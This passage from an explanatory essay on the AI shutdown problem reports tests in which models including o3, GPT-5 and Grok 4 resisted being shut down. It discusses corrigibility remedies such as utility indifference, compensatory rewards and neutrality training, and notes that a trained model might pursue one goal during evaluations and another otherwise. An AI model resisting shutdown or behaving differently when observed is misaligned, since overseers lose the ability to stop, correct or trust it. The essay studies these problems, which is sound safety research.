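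Thorstad adds that nobody would have been significantly harmed in this test, that it used a single kind of task, and that most of the remaining trouble came from Grok 4. He thinks the results for the other twelve models could even count as evidence against widespread resistance. That seems too generous, because o3 and GPT-5 resisted in most trials when nobody had told them not to, and an off switch that works only with carefully worded instructions is a weak safeguard. The models also date from 2025, so these rates may not hold for newer ones.

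For utility indifference, why a model resists shutdown matters more than how often it does. Making stopping and finishing the task equally valuable is the right kind of remedy if the model resists because it values finishing more. But if it resists because it has misread which instruction takes priority, there may be no difference in value to correct, and clearer wording of the instructions is enough.

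### Whether there is anything to edit

ScienceAlert quotes Petr Lebedev, a spokesperson for Palisade, as saying that no single line of code could be changed to alter the models' behaviour directly. A commenter raised the same difficulty with Armstrong in 2010, asking what would happen if an AI had no separate piece of code for its goals.

Designers could write the goal into a prompt instead. Conitzer points out that a prompt is only one influence on a language model's output. If a model trained to complete every objective it receives is prompted to shut down quickly, and to do useful work only if it can't shut down, it might finish the work first. A prompt that said "value being stopped as much as continuing" could fail in the same way. If designers train the goal into the model, it may seem to pursue that goal during evaluations and pursue something else the rest of the time.

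Another approach is to infer what a model values from what it chooses. Under Thornley and colleagues' purely behavioural definition, an agent prefers one option to another if it would reliably choose the first, and has no preference if it would choose between them at random. By that definition, Qwen preferred long runs before its training and had no preference afterwards. With enough such choices, one could try to assign a number to every outcome and treat those numbers as the model's utility function.

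But those numbers would only describe the model's choices. Adding 6 to the number for shutdown would not change the model, so designers would still have to train it until its choices matched the new numbers. The numbers might also be unstable. Grok 4's resistance fell from 67 to 2 per cent when the researchers strengthened one instruction, although the task and the shutdown stayed the same. A utility function fitted to its choices under the first wording would have predicted the wrong behaviour under the second. And no utility function can represent the preferences of an agent with preferential gaps.

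Armstrong's compensatory rewards are closer to something designers could train. They depend on the agent's estimate of the reward it will receive, and PPO and A2C both learn such an estimate during training. In a gridworld, designers could use it to calculate how much reward the agent would lose by being stopped, and give it that much reward in compensation. But errors in the estimate would make the compensation too large or too small, and the agent would again have a reason to seek or avoid shutdown.

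The research covered here includes no test of Armstrong's matched utility on a current language model. *Towards shutdownable agents* says that many proposals for the shutdown problem are hard to implement with machine learning or hard to test on today's agents. It names three exceptions: safe interruptibility, Thornley's training for neutrality, and a 2025 method by R. J. Hudson. Hudson's method is the closest of the three to Armstrong's, since it trains agents to act as though they could refuse a shutdown request without losing anything, and then to accept the request when it comes. The most direct test of a matched utility is still Holtman's simulated car factory, where the agent had an explicit reward function and a perfect model of its world.
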